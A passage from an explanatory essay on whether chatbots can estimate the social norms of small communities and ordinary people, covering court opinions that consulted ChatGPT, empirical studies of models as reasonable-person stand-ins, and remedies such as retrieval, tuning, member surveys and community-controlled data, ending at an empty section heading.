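None of these studies tests chatbots on a minority's norms the way Strimling and colleagues tested them on the norms of Americans in general. Such a test would involve asking a few hundred members of a community to rate behaviour among themselves. It would concentrate on acts that they and the majority rate differently, because otherwise a chatbot that reproduced only the majority's norms could still score well.

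Suppose the majority's average for an act is M, the community's is m and the chatbot's estimate for the community is e. Then

(e − M) / (m − M)

is 0 if the chatbot has given the majority's norm, and 1 if it has the community's norm right. A value above 1 means that it has exaggerated the difference, as a stereotype would, and a negative value means that it has the difference backwards. In the invented Deaf club, if hearing people rated flicking the lights at 3, the chatbot's estimate of 3 would score 0. No persona study can supply these numbers, because none of them asks members how they rate an act.

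The standard tests that developers use are unlikely to reveal the problem either. *Whose Facts Count?* (2026), an audit of factual accuracy tests, found that they barely cover knowledge that communities keep in memory and pass on by word of mouth, which is how many small communities teach their manners.

### When members disagree among themselves

A test of this kind assumes that the community has a norm, which by Bicchieri's definition requires shared expectations. Black Americans, autistic people and Generation Z are large categories whose members mostly don't know one another and may share no rule on many questions. A chatbot that treats such a group as uniform can report a norm that doesn't exist.

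One example is how members like others to speak to them. When Wang and colleagues had Llama 2 answer as a Black woman, it began most of its answers with "Oh, girl". Basoah and colleagues tested how people respond when a chatbot uses their group's language. They recruited 498 speakers of African American English and 487 speakers of queer slang, who answered difficult questions about two short videos with suggestions from a simulated chatbot. The chatbot used standard American English for one video and the participant's own dialect or slang for the other.

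Speakers of African American English trusted the chatbot more when it used standard English, and preferred that version. Speakers of queer slang had no significant preference overall, which could mean that they didn't mind or that they were divided. They felt more as though someone was there when the chatbot used their slang, but found the standard English version less frustrating. There is no simple answer to whether LGBTQ+ people like it when others use their slang, and they may feel differently about a friend using it than about a machine.

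Chatbots are poor at describing such divisions. Lin and Wei asked models to predict how a community would divide its support among several replies, and compared the predicted ranking with the real one. On a scale where 1 means a perfect match and 0 means no relation, the best model, Grok-4, scored 0.17.

Some disagreements disappear when the question names a smaller group. For example, a visitor to the temple of a Hindu school that forbids idols needs to know that school's own norm. But there is likely to be less text about a smaller group, so a chatbot has to rely more on text about the larger group.

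Disagreement also makes it hard to say when a chatbot is wrong. Some autistic participants liked the cautious advice and others hated it, though both groups were judging the same kind of answer. If Wohn and colleagues had interviewed only one of these groups, they might have reported that the models understood autistic people well, or not at all.

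## Can a court use a chatbot as a stand-in for the ordinary person?

Courts often have to decide what ordinary people know, what they think a word means, or what conduct they would consider reasonable. A few American judges have asked chatbots such questions, mostly in separate opinions that set no precedent.

### The dog in the hot car

In *Ross v. United States* (2025), three judges on the D.C. Court of Appeals argued over ChatGPT's answers. Niya Ross had left her dog Cinnamon in a parked car for about an hour and twenty minutes on a September afternoon in 2023, when the temperature in Washington was about 98°F (37°C). The windows were open a few inches. A passer-by heard barking and called for help, and firefighters freed the dog well before Ross returned. A trial judge convicted her of animal cruelty.

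The appeal judges reversed the conviction two to one. Prosecutors hadn't shown how hot the car was or that Cinnamon had suffered, and an animal control officer had testified that she "looked fine". The prosecution replied that everyone knows a dog would suffer in those conditions. The majority held that common knowledge could not replace the missing evidence.

In his dissent, Judge Joshua Deahl checked his own sense of common knowledge against ChatGPT. He asked whether it was harmful to leave a dog in a car for that long, in that heat, with the windows down a few inches. ChatGPT said it was "very harmful". He then asked about a 1970 case in which the court had overturned the conviction of someone who left a German shepherd outdoors for five hours at about 25°F (−4°C). ChatGPT said that it depended on the dog's health, coat and shelter. Deahl thought both replies matched common sense and supported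 convicting Ross but not the shepherd's owner.

The majority responded in a footnote with a ChatGPT query of its own. In 2017 the court had ruled that jurors could not infer that a ten-year-old Dodge Intrepid was worth at least $1,000 just because it ran and looked decent. ChatGPT's estimate for such a car was $3,000 to $5,000, so a confident answer from it was a poor guide to what the court would accept as proof. Deahl then asked whether the car was worth more than $1,000 "beyond a reasonable doubt", and the reply was that this depended on mileage and condition. When he used the same phrase in his question about the dog, the answer was still yes. The two sides had worded the car question differently, and each received a reply that suited its argument, which is consistent with the research on wording.

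Judge John Howard, who had joined the majority, wrote separately about the risks of using chatbots in court. Some chatbots learn from what users type, so part of a draft opinion might turn up in a stranger's conversation. A judge who uploaded the briefs early might also reveal which judges are on the case, which the court keeps private until a week before the hearing. Howard also warned about bias and said judges need to understand these tools even if they avoid them. He saw no leak in this case because his colleagues' questions were general, and he approved of their using ChatGPT to think through the case without letting it decide.

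### Harmful, or widely known to be harmful?

Deahl asked ChatGPT about dogs and used the answer as evidence of what people commonly know. He acknowledged that ChatGPT was "definitely not" a good proxy for common knowledge, since it could also name the forty-first element (niobium). But he argued that if a claim is true, that is slight evidence that it is common knowledge, and if it is false, that is much stronger evidence that it isn't.

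He was right about this, but it makes ChatGPT's "yes" very weak evidence. Suppose a judge starts out 80% sure that the danger is common knowledge. The judge gives a 15% chance that it is real but not widely known, and a 5% chance that it isn't real. Suppose also that ChatGPT would say "yes" 99%, 95% and 10% of the time in those three situations. After a "yes", the probability that the danger is common knowledge is

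(0.80 × 0.99) / (0.80 × 0.99 + 0.15 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.10) = 0.84

These numbers are invented, but any chatbot that is good at obscure facts gives a similar result. The "yes" raises the judge's confidence only from 80% to 84%, whereas a "no" would have cut it to 13%. Deahl also had three law clerks repeat the question, and all three got a "yes". Their results confirm ChatGPT's answer about dogs but add almost no evidence about what people know.

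Deahl could have asked ChatGPT what percentage of adults in Washington would expect a dog to come to harm in those conditions. A survey could check that answer. But even a perfect answer wouldn't have met the majority's objection that a common belief may be wrong about a particular dog in a particular car. According to a government web page the majority cited, the air under trees can be up to 25°F cooler than the air above nearby blacktop. The judges disagreed about how much shade Ross's car had, and the question Deahl did ask didn't mention shade.

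*D.C. Judge Uses ChatGPT*, a post on The Volokh Conspiracy, a blog written mostly by law professors, called this a step beyond using AI to help interpret a statute and was "quite skeptical" of it.

### What words ordinarily mean

Kevin Newsom of the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court in the American South, is the judge best known for using a chatbot to help interpret words. In *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Company* (2024), a landscaper wanted his insurer to defend him in a lawsuit over an injury on a trampoline he had installed. One question was whether installing it counted as "landscaping". The court decided the case on another ground, but Newsom wrote a separate opinion about asking ChatGPT what the word means. He found its answer "less nutty than I had feared" (Sandgrund, 2026, *The Plain and Ordinary Meaning of Insurance Contracts*). Newsom proposed only that chatbots might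 supply "additional datapoints" alongside dictionaries and other interpretive tools, according to AEI's *The Judiciary, Generative AI, and Ordinary Meanings*.

A chatbot suits this use better than Deahl's because its training text directly records how people use "landscaping", but only indirectly records what they know about dogs. Newsom acknowledged that the text contains little writing by people with limited internet access, who he thought were disproportionately rural or from minorities, but he replied that dictionaries have the same fault.

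A few months later, in *United States v. Deleon*, the Eleventh Circuit (2024) had to decide whether a robber had "physically restrained" a cashier by pointing a gun at the cashier without touching them. Precedent settled the matter, but Newsom again wrote separately, this time about putting the same question to several chatbots repeatedly. Greenberg Traurig's *‘Sequel’ Concurrence on AI Use in Legal Interpretation* (2024) calls this a "mini experiment". The replies varied in wording but shared a core meaning, and Newsom thought the variation resembled that of everyday speech.

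Getting the same answer from a chatbot ten times doesn't show that ordinary people agree on it. The ten replies are samples of one model's output, which usually varies less than people's answers do. Even if a third of the public understood "physically restrained" differently from the rest, the ten replies might still agree.

Sandgrund also describes *Chaudhry v. Thorsen*, a March 2026 decision in which a federal court in Illinois considered statements suggesting that a teacher was "grooming" a student. The defendants offered a chatbot's answer to show that "groomer" could have an innocent meaning, such as a man on his wedding day or someone who cares for animals. The court said this was not the kind of use Newsom had envisioned. A word's possible meanings don't show what a reader would take it to mean in context. Newsom and his law clerk Alana Frederick drew much the same distinction in the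 *Yale Law Journal* in May 2026, but they still thought language models could help show how a reader would understand a word in context. Other scholars argued in the 2026 article "Generative Misinterpretation" that models aren't yet fit for judges' chambers, because their answers are inconsistent and may not measure ordinary meaning at all.

### Putting chatbots in the jury box

Courts come closer to social norms when they decide what is "reasonable". Someone who injures another person usually has to pay if they failed to take reasonable care, and jurors decide what reasonable care required. Two studies have tested whether models judge reasonableness as lay people do.

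Arbel (2025), in *The Generative Reasonable Person*, repeated three published experiments with up to eight models, including GPT-5 Chat, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and collected nearly 10,000 judgements. Each run started with no memory of the others, so a model couldn't adjust its answer in one condition to fit its answer in another. In each run of the main tests, the model also played an invented person with a given age, income, politics and personality. Arbel had earlier co-written an article that Newsom partly relied on in *Snell*.

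- **Negligence:** Someone causes an accident after failing to take a precaution. The researchers varied whether 90% or 10% of people take it, and whether it is cheap or costly. Legal textbooks emphasise cost, but people cared far more about what others do.
- **Consent:** A customer buys something only to earn reward points. The clerk lies either about what the product is or about the points. People said that the lie about points mattered more to the customer, yet they thought the customer had consented more in that case.
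- **A hidden fee:** A contract's fine print allows a $2.99 fee that the seller had said didn't exist. People thought a court would probably enforce the fee, were less sure that the customer had consented to it, and rated it lowest for fairness.

The models reproduced all three patterns, with a few exceptions among individual models. The sizes were often wrong:

| | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
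| Added blame when the precaution is common (21-point scale) | 4.98 | 9.71 |
| Added blame when the precaution is cheap (21-point scale) | 1.11 | 4.41 |
| Consent after a lie about the product (1 to 7) | 3.68 | 2.08 |
| Consent after a lie about the points (1 to 7) | 4.72 | 2.42 |

Arbel concludes that models are better at identifying what tends to matter to people than at estimating how much. This fits the negligence results, but the consent results are worse than that. The midpoint of the 1-to-7 scale is 4, so people leaned towards saying that the customer who was misled about points had consented, while the models' ratings were fairly firmly on the side of no consent. A model that had passed Arbel's test could therefore give a judge the opposite of ordinary people's view.

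Judges are also unlikely to ask a model to play an invented person. When Arbel left that instruction out of the negligence test, the effect of common practice was 8.50 points and the effect of cost was 6.75. People had given common practice about four and a half times as much weight as cost, but without the instruction the models gave it only a quarter more, which made their answers more like the textbooks.

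The hidden-fee experiment was meant to show whether models answer more like lay people or lawyers. Five of the eight models came closer to lay people, but that split could easily arise by chance. Lawyers had also ranked enforcement, consent and fairness in the same order as lay people, so matching that order doesn't show which group a model resembles. The models may also have learned from the results of the three original experiments, which were all published by 2021. Arbel concedes that this is possible to some extent.

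For *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026) recruited 500 people online and asked them 25 questions that called for a quantity, such as how many weeks a building project may run late. About half the participants gave the amount they considered reasonable, and the rest gave the amount they considered ideal. The researchers then asked 26 models from 2024 and 2025 for the reasonable amount, putting each question to each model 20 times.

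The models' answers had a significantly different distribution from people's on 23 of the 25 questions, and tended to be higher or lower on 19. The researchers still conclude that models generally track human judgement, because most of the differences were moderate. These are some of the larger ones:

| | People's median | Models' median |
|---|---|---|
| Length of a traffic stop | 12 minutes | 15 minutes |
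| Wait for a criminal trial | 6 weeks | 12 weeks |
| Detention of an immigrant before removal | 10 days | 90 days |
| Share of a carmaker's profits spent on extra safety features | 15% | 5% |
| Ban on working for a competitor | 6 months | 12 months |

The models' typical answers and people's differed ninefold on how long the government may lock someone up. That difference seems to contradict the paper's claim that the two were never "wildly divergent."

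Patel and colleagues suggest that models' answers may favour governments and corporations, though they didn't design the questions to test this. Some of these answers may instead come from written rules. American immigration law sets a 90-day period for removing someone after a final order. When asked how much notice a landlord should give before entering, nearly all the models gave 24 hours, a figure found in many state laws. The researchers observe that models sometimes treat a flexible standard as a fixed rule. An answer recalled from a statute is like one a lawyer might give, so it doesn't help a court that wants to know what lay people think.

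Both studies find that models capture the broad pattern of lay judgement but miss its spread or its size. Arbel finds that the models' judgements resemble those of ordinary consumers, whereas Patel and colleagues find a slight tilt towards more educated people. The studies' main conclusions sound similar partly because Arbel mostly tested whether judgements moved in the right direction. But a court usually needs to know their level. For example, knowing that jurors dislike long delays doesn't settle whether a shop left a spill on the floor for too long. Newer models might do better on either test.

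### Why the reasonable person isn't the average person

A court couldn't determine what is reasonable even from a perfect estimate of what people do. Rane (2024) points out in *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI* that the average driver may occasionally text at the wheel, but the reasonable person does not. In a 1932 case about tugboats without working radios, Judge Learned Hand wrote that reasonable prudence is usually common prudence, "but strictly it is never its measure", because a whole trade can be careless.

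Lay people seem to draw a similar distinction. Patel and colleagues took 13 of their questions from a 2018 study by Kevin Tobia, who found that people's idea of a reasonable amount generally falls between what they think is average and what they think is ideal. If people believe that building projects typically run eight weeks late and ideally wouldn't run late at all, they might call four weeks reasonable. In Bicchieri's terms, the judgement mixes an empirical expectation with a normative one. So a lawyer who asks a chatbot how late projects usually run will get a figure that is too lenient, while asking how late they should run may produce one that is too strict.

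Arbel sorts legal tests by how much they depend on public opinion. Whether an advertisement would mislead a reasonable consumer is largely a factual question about consumers, so a good estimate of their views could nearly answer it. Negligence is only partly a factual question. Constitutional limits on the police often exist to protect people from the majority, so a survey of the majority, real or simulated, has the least authority there.

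### Whose idea of proper conduct?

Legal scholars were criticising the reasonable person standard before chatbots existed. Feminist writers have long said that the reasonable person was in practice a reasonable man. Patel and colleagues cite Martha Chamallas (2018) and Dan Kahan and Donald Braman (2006) for the argument that a standard that looks neutral may treat one group's view of proper conduct as everyone's. For example, men and women may disagree about whether a man's mistake about consent to sexual touching was reasonable, and Black and white Americans may disagree about a police stop.

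A chatbot could make this worse, because it tends to give the most common view. Arbel calls this tendency a "majoritarian bent" and considers it useful for simulating a reasonable person but dangerous for minorities. As a check, Arbel suggests having models answer as members of minority groups and comparing the results. But models often portray such groups as outsiders imagine them, so the check could introduce stereotypes while appearing to correct for bias. Arbel also recommends consulting the communities themselves, which is sounder.

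Patel and colleagues tested directly whether the models' answers were closer to those of some demographic groups than others. Across all 25 questions, the models' answers were closer to those of men, white people, people aged 45 or over and people with at least a bachelor's degree, but the differences were tiny. The largest was for education, where a set of answers drawn at random from graduates would be closer to the models' than one drawn from non-graduates roughly 57% of the time. For men compared with women, the figure is about 53%.

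The statistical tests make these differences look more certain than they are. The researchers repeatedly recombined the answers of about 250 people into thousands of simulated respondents, and with enough simulated respondents almost any difference becomes statistically significant. The finding about age also conflicts with that of Galarnyk and colleagues, who found that the models they tested came closest to people under 40.

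This weak result does not dispel the critics' worry, because the study barely tested it. The human groups differed significantly on only three questions: lawyers' fees, interest rates and the price of a permit for a demonstration. If men and women agree about how late a builder may be, that question cannot show whose views a chatbot's answers match more closely. Few of the questions resemble the disputes that concern Chamallas and others, and none is about sexual touching.

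### Compared with a judge's hunch

The best defence of consulting a chatbot is that judges already guess what ordinary people think. In a 1999 case, a judge ruled that no reasonable person would have taken seriously a Pepsi commercial's offer of a fighter jet for reward points. The advertisement was aimed at teenagers, and Arbel observes that the judge had no way to find out what they thought. Arbel also quotes the legal scholar Mayo Moran's remark that the reasonable person often bears "a rather suspicious similarity to the judge". In *Ross*, Deahl noted that he grew up in Arizona and had probably had more painful experiences with hot cars than most people.

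This defence is strong for everyday manners. Chatbots estimated average American opinion more accurately than almost any individual's own opinion did, and there is no reason to expect judges to be exceptions. A chatbot's answer is also easier to challenge than a hunch if the judge publishes the question. In *Ross*, each side could test the other's method by typing in a different prompt. Arbel would require courts to disclose the model and the prompt, and would let both parties propose alternatives.

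The defence is weaker when a case involves a small community or a divided public, because the chatbot may be no more representative than the judge. Courts that all consult the same few chatbots could also all repeat the same mistake, whereas one judge's odd assumptions affect only that judge's cases, and several judges hear an appeal together. The judge's hunch can still shape the chatbot's answer, since the judge chooses the wording and decides when to stop asking. Newsom himself listed the risk that people would try different models and prompts until they got the answer they wanted.

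Judges can also use surveys, which Arbel may underrate. Arbel presents them as slow and costly, citing an estimate of $65,000 for one by a federal agency. Patel and colleagues paid participants an average of $12.57 an hour for a survey that took under seven minutes, so paying all 500 people cost about $700, before any recruitment fees. A survey fit for court would cost more, because experts have to design it and the other side will want to challenge it. But a court could reasonably expect the parties to conduct one when a case depends on what ordinary people think.

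## What would make the answers better for small communities?

The quickest remedy is for the user to ask a better question, which takes a minute. Supplying documents or retraining a model takes a developer, surveying members takes researchers, and a community may need years to build its own collection. Hardly anyone has tested these remedies on the manners of a small community. Most of the evidence comes from related tasks, such as cultural quizzes, opinion surveys and speech recognition.

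### Asking a better question

Suppose a hearing person types "Is it rude to talk at a Deaf club?" The chatbot has to guess the country, what "talk" means and who would be offended, and it will probably return a single verdict. This version leaves less to guesswork:

> I'm hearing and know a little British Sign Language. A friend has invited me to a social evening at a Deaf club in Bristol. How would the regulars react if I spoke to another hearing guest without signing? If their views would differ, roughly what share would mind, and why? Please search for what Deaf people have written about this and link to it, and tell me if you find nothing.

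Naming the community and the place is necessary, but naming the community helped GPT-4o only a little in Goyal and colleagues' Reddit study. The community's own words seem to help more. Lin and Wei gave models either basic details about a Reddit community, a summary of its values or its members' past conversations. Predictions improved with each step, and the raw conversations worked best. If the club has a page for visitors, pasting it in will probably do more good than describing the club at greater length. (Pasting in a private group chat is another matter, since the other members haven't agreed to it.)

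Asking what share of a community would object to something lets the chatbot report disagreement. The estimate isn't very reliable, because models are poor at predicting how a community divides. The reasons for objecting are more useful, since a guest who knows them can often avoid the problem.

Asking for links matters because a chatbot generally can't trace an answer to particular pages in its training text. It may also invent a source, so the user has to open the links. If the search finds nothing by Deaf writers, the user at least learns that the answer is a guess based on other groups.

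The last step is to ask the friend, who can give only one member's opinion but has knowledge of this club that no chatbot can supply. Members of small groups can get tired of answering the same questions from strangers, so it helps to read what they have published first.

### Giving the chatbot documents

Developers can automate the pasting. In *retrieval-augmented generation*, a program searches a collection of documents for passages related to the question and adds them to the prompt. *Knowledge-Graph Based Augmentation versus Retrieval Augmented Generation for Cultural-Related Question Answering* (Poulenard, Karmim and Barrière, 2026) argues that this is needed because facts about underrepresented regions such as Latin America appear too rarely in training text for a model to memorise them reliably.

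Lee, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Cultural Knowledge Processing in Large Language Models*, tried this for the Hakka, a minority in Taiwan with their own language. They cut an archive of Hakka texts into passages of about 150 tokens (words or fragments of words). For each question, the system normally gave the model up to three of the passages closest in meaning. Specialists in Hakka culture checked the 10,158 multiple-choice test questions, which covered subjects such as festivals, food, architecture and customs.

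Three models scored between 80% and 82% without the archive and between 90% and 93% with it. The gain was largest on questions about plain facts, where Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from 77% to 97%. Scores rose only one to three points on questions that called for a new idea, such as how to promote Hakka culture.

This is close to the best case for retrieval because the researchers generated the questions from reference works that included a Hakka encyclopedia, and they name the same encyclopedia among the sources a model could search. But a visitor's question about a Hakka family dinner may have no answer in any archive, so retrieval may not help with it.

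A search program returns its closest matches even when none is relevant, and irrelevant matches can make an answer worse. Zhang, Li and colleagues measured this in *NORMCRAFT* (2026) with a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, on two sets of questions from people who needed cultural advice. They counted how many replies included at least one norm that matched the reference answer. Besides retrieval, they tested having a second, larger model write out the relevant norms first. They used the larger model as released and again after training it on 1,290 examples built from 610 norms in 124 countries and regions.

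| Help given to the small model | SafeWorld questions | CultureBank questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.4% | 81.3% |
| Three norms found by keyword search | 50.9% | 45.3% |
| Norms written by the larger model, untrained | 72.7% | 67.7% |
| Norms written by the larger model, trained | 76.8% | 81.6% |

Retrieval nearly halved the score on CultureBank. It searched only the norms in the training examples, which came from different sources than the test questions, so the three statements it returned were probably often irrelevant. A developer who adds a community's documents therefore also needs a way to detect when those documents don't contain the answer.

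On SafeWorld, about 20 of the 24 points gained came from the larger model before any training, though the paper attributes the improvement to its training method. Two people who checked replies to 50 of the SafeWorld questions found a matching norm in 73% of replies that used the trained model and 75% of those that used the untrained one with three worked examples. Training mattered more on CultureBank, where the untrained model made the answers worse and training reversed that. All the norms were filed under countries or regions, and the gains on SafeWorld were largest for the smallest models, so a leading chatbot might improve much less when asked about a subculture.

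### Tuning on members' judgements

A developer can also tune a model on a community's own judgements, so that it doesn't need documents from the community to answer each question. In Goyal and colleagues' Reddit study, a small program trained on the communities' votes easily beat GPT-4o. But that program had thousands of votes to learn from, and a Deaf club doesn't have that many.

A small set of labelled examples may be enough for some improvement. *Towards Low-Resource Alignment to Diverse Perspectives with Sparse Feedback* (Luo, Dahan and Zhu, 2025) tests steering, which usually means adjusting a model's internal activity while it answers instead of retraining it. With only 50 labelled examples, steering consistently beat both a plain prompt and a prompt containing a few examples. The paper's methods reduced false alarms in detecting hate speech and misinformation, and brought answers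 closer to the spread of opinion in international surveys. A club could write 50 judgements about its own manners in an evening, but nobody has shown that these improvements would carry over to manners.

Lin and Wei tuned a small model on the preferences of many Reddit communities, then used it to predict individuals' answers to a social survey. It did better than a model given only each person's demographic details, so what it learned from the communities was evidently useful beyond Reddit.

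Tuning a model towards a group's usual answer can hide the members who disagree. *Aligned but Flattened* (2026) reports that models tuned for cultural alignment picked up the most prominent values but lost diversity. For one type of Nigerian respondent, the match between the Qwen models' answers and people's fell 27%, from 51.52 to 37.59. The other model families also got worse for these respondents.

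Much depends on what the training counts as a right answer. *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* (2026), which examines whether tuning a model to a group's opinions also makes it more sycophantic, uses a common method. For 1,330 American survey questions and 13 demographic groups, the researchers paired a reply giving the group's most common answer with a reply giving a different one, and trained the model to prefer the first. Suppose 55% of a club's members would mind a guest speaking without signing and 45% wouldn't. A model trained this way learns that members mind, just as it would if the split were 99 to 1.

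The alternative is to train on everyone's answers, so the model minimizes its error by predicting 55%. It then also has to tell the user about the split, whereas chatbots usually give one confident answer.

Recruiting a wider range of people to rate chatbots' replies is easier than either method, but it may not change much. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (2025), researchers tuned models on feedback from different groups, such as Black and White raters or liberals and conservatives. The models differed by 0.05 or less on the study's scores for toxicity and emotional awareness. Those scores measure tone, and a chatbot with a warm tone can still get a community's rules wrong.

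### Asking members, and combining their answers with the chatbots'

Every method so far needs some record of what members think, and a survey is the most direct way to get one. Researchers could ask a few hundred members to rate the acts on which they differ most from the majority. The ratings would also provide the missing test of chatbots on minority norms. If a community is too small or too wary for a survey that size, a handful of answers can still improve on the chatbots' estimates.

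In *Wisdom from Diversity*, the study most relevant to this question, Abels and Lenaerts had people and 18 models judge whether news headlines were real. Half were genuine. In the other half, the researchers had swapped the groups, so a headline about men doing better than women became one about women doing better than men. The bias in the table is how much more believable the judges found genuine headlines that favoured White people over Black people, on a scale from 0 to 1.

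| | Headlines judged correctly | Ethnic bias |
|---|---|---|
| One person, on average | 55% | 0.17 |
| Plain average of people | 61% | 0.17 |
| Plain average of models | 65% | 0.24 |
| Plain average of people and models | 64% | 0.21 |
| Weighted average of models | 70% | 0.14 |
| Weighted average of people | 75% | 0.08 |
| Weighted average of people and models | 78% | 0.05 |

Abels and Lenaerts conclude that averaging models can make bias worse. For ethnicity, averaging did not change the size of the bias, since the 18 models' separate biases in this column also average 0.24, but it made the bias look more consistent. On altered headlines about gender, only a minority of models showed a statistically clear bias, but the models' average did, because averaging cancels random variation and keeps whatever the models have in common. On a measure of shared mistakes, where 0 means no overlap beyond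 chance and 1 means complete overlap, the models scored 0.86 and people 0.39.

Adding more people to the average didn't remove the bias either, since many of them had the same prejudice. The large reduction came from a program that learned whose judgements had been reliable on each subject (age, ethnicity or gender) and gave those people's judgements more weight. It could do this only because the researchers knew which headlines were genuine. For a community's norms, the right answers would have to come from a survey of members, so weighting doesn't remove the need to ask them.

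Members have an advantage on their own norms that those participants didn't have on headlines, because their views are what the chatbot is trying to estimate. Suppose all chatbots share a typical error of b when they estimate a community's average rating. Asking more chatbots leaves that error at b. If members' ratings have a standard deviation of s, the average of k randomly chosen members typically misses the community's average by s/√k. The best mixture of the two gives the members' average a weight of

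w = b² / (b² + s²/k)

In the American survey, the spread s was about 2 points on the scale from 0 to 9, judging by the reported uncertainty of the survey's averages. The table assumes the same spread for the community. It also assumes a shared chatbot error of 2 points, an invented figure.

| Members asked | Error of chatbots alone | Error of members alone | Error of the best mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
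| 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.41 |
| 3 | 2.00 | 1.15 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 2.00 | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| 10 | 2.00 | 0.63 | 0.60 |

Three members' answers are more accurate together than those of any number of chatbots, and once ten members have answered, adding chatbots' answers barely helps. When the two are combined, each member's answer should count for more if the chatbots know less about the group. Five members' answers should get 83% of the weight, but they would get 38% if the chatbots' error were only 0.7, about what GPT-4.5 managed for Americans in general.

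Members' ratings of a few acts can also improve the chatbots' estimates for acts that nobody asked members about. If members rate ten acts and the chatbots turn out to be 1.5 points too strict on average, a researcher can add 1.5 to the chatbots' other estimates. This corrects only a general tendency to be too strict or too lenient. It won't help with the lights at the Deaf club if the chatbots are too strict about those and too lenient about everything else.

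The calculation assumes a random sample of members, but the ones who answer are often the most committed or the easiest to find. If they all belong to the same faction, asking more of them won't help, for the same reason that asking more chatbots doesn't. Even an accurate average can hide a split among the members.

### Collections that communities control

A community can also record its own language and customs and decide who may use the recordings. The best-documented example is Te Hiku Media, a Māori radio station that belongs to five tribes in the far north of New Zealand. Its technology handles speech rather than social norms, but anyone collecting a community's norms would face the same decisions about who may use them.

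According to *Power to the People?* (2022), Māori speakers recorded and labelled 300 hours of speech in ten days in 2018, enough to start building tools such as speech recognition. Leoni, Steven and colleagues (2024) report in *Solving Failure Modes in the Creation of Trustworthy Language Technologies* that the training data for a station's Māori transcription system later grew from about 400 to 5,000 hours, while the system's word error rate fell from 27% to 10%.

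In one case, community control stopped the release of a faulty version of the system. The new version had a lower error rate, but the station's language specialists noticed that it no longer handled a local pronunciation. Speakers in the region say the "wh" in many words as "h", and the system had begun to turn *whakamua* (forward) into *haka mua*, which makes no sense. The team suspected that 930 extra hours of English had caused the problem, and fixed it by adding about 90 hours of recordings rich in regional speech and more than 500 hours of artificial examples that switched between languages. A company looking only at the average score would probably have released the faulty version because it worked better for most speakers, even though it worked worse for the people it was built for.

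Smaller groups have begun similar work. *Vavanagi* (2026) describes a platform for Hula, a language of Papua New Guinea with about 10,000 speakers, where volunteers translate sentences and elders review them. The community runs the project and governs the data. According to The IBR's *Teaching the machines to speak*, Te Hiku Media's Papa Reo project aims to let other small language communities build speech tools while keeping control of their recordings.

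#### Terms of use

Indigenous organisations have written principles for such control. The Global Indigenous Data Alliance published the CARE principles in 2019, and *IKTRACE* (2026) sets out what the letters stand for:

- **Collective benefit:** the community as a whole should gain from the use of its data.
- **Authority to control:** the community decides who may use the data and how.
- **Responsibility:** those who use the data answer for how that use serves the community.
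- **Ethics:** the community's rights and wellbeing come first at every stage.

First Nations in Canada use a stricter set of principles called OCAP (ownership, control, access and possession). *From Autonomy to Sovereignty* (2026) explains that OCAP also requires communities to hold the data themselves. Te Hiku Media wrote its own principles into a licence named after *kaitiakitanga*, or guardianship. It rejected companies' offers to buy its recordings, and ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, reports that the licence covers all of Te Hiku Media's outside partnerships.

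#### Should a community want to be in the training text?

The argument for inclusion is that a community can't keep itself out of the training text by staying quiet. Tourists, novelists and former members will still write about it, and if the text contains nothing by members, a chatbot will repeat those other accounts. Members then face the results in offices, schools and courts. *Who Owns the Future?* (Tukaki, 2026) reports Māori technology leader Dan Te Whenua Walker's view that Indigenous communities need to help shape AI and not merely consume it.

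The case for staying out is partly about who profits. The technologist Amber Craig argues that Māori data should stay in Māori hands because companies that "don't care about us" will take its value away (quoted in Hill (2026), *Māori tech expert pushes back against AI’s grab for Indigenous knowledge*). The Māori speakers who recorded the 300 hours had another reason to stay out, because they expected people with no connection to the language to shape its future if companies got the recordings. Some knowledge is also meant only for certain people, and a chatbot will tell anyone. A community can't easily withdraw its text later either, because deleting a document doesn't remove what a model has already learned from it.

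Giving a developer the community's text may not make a chatbot's answers more accurate. A few hundred pages are a tiny part of a collection of trillions of words, and the developer's filters may discard them. Judging by the evidence about the Hakka archive, a chatbot can answer much better by consulting documents when someone asks, without having trained on them. As a compromise, the community could keep its archive on its own terms and publish a short guide to what it wants visitors to know. It could correct the guide or take it down later, although anyone crawling the open web may still collect a copy.

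Communities can also make agreements with large companies. *Standard Language Ideology in AI-Generated Language* (2024) describes a 2024 agreement between Microsoft and Te Tumu Paeroa, the office of the Māori Trustee, to store Māori data in New Zealand under Māori rules. The agreement covers only where the data is stored and who governs it, not what chatbots say about Māori.

All of this depends on having someone who can agree or refuse on the community's behalf. Te Hiku Media answers to five tribes, and a Deaf club has a committee. Autistic people and competitive birdwatchers have associations at most, and any member of either group can post its customs on Reddit without asking the others.

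## Does knowing what most people expect settle what to do?

Suppose a Deaf woman runs two gatherings, a social evening at her Deaf club and a weekly meeting at an office where all her colleagues can hear. She wants to start each one by flicking the lights to get everyone's attention. She asks a chatbot what most people would think, and it answers that they would find it rude. Suppose that answer is correct. The regulars at her club consider it perfectly polite, but there are too few of them to make the answer wrong.

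She has learned a fact about other people's attitudes. Philosophers disagree about whether such a fact gives her a reason to do anything.

### Norms as something others rely on

One argument for following norms is that other people plan around them. Valentini (2024), in *Do Socially Constructed Norms have Moral Force?*, lists three familiar principles that explain many cases:

- People shouldn't expose others to the risk of harm, so drivers should follow traffic rules.
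- People should honour others' legitimate expectations, so diners should tip where waiters count on it.
- People shouldn't free-ride on others' cooperation, so they should pay taxes for services they use.

On this view, a correct report from a chatbot is useful because it tells the user what others are counting on.

In their 2013 book *Explaining Norms*, Geoffrey Brennan and three colleagues argue that the main function of norms is to make people accountable to one another. Their favourite example is the Oxford custom of passing the port to the left. A don who passes it to the right harms nobody, but the others may still object, because passing it left is "the done thing" there.

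Gaus's 2014 review of *Explaining Norms* points out that someone can disapprove of eating sushi without holding sushi lovers to account. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2025), in *What Are Social Norms?*, similarly doubt that Italians' expectations about when to drink cappuccino give anyone a reason to drink it at the usual time. A chatbot's answer that "most people would find it rude" could describe either mild distaste or a demand that people feel entitled to make. A user can find out which by also asking whether people would think they had a right to complain.

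### Norms as mere facts about attitudes

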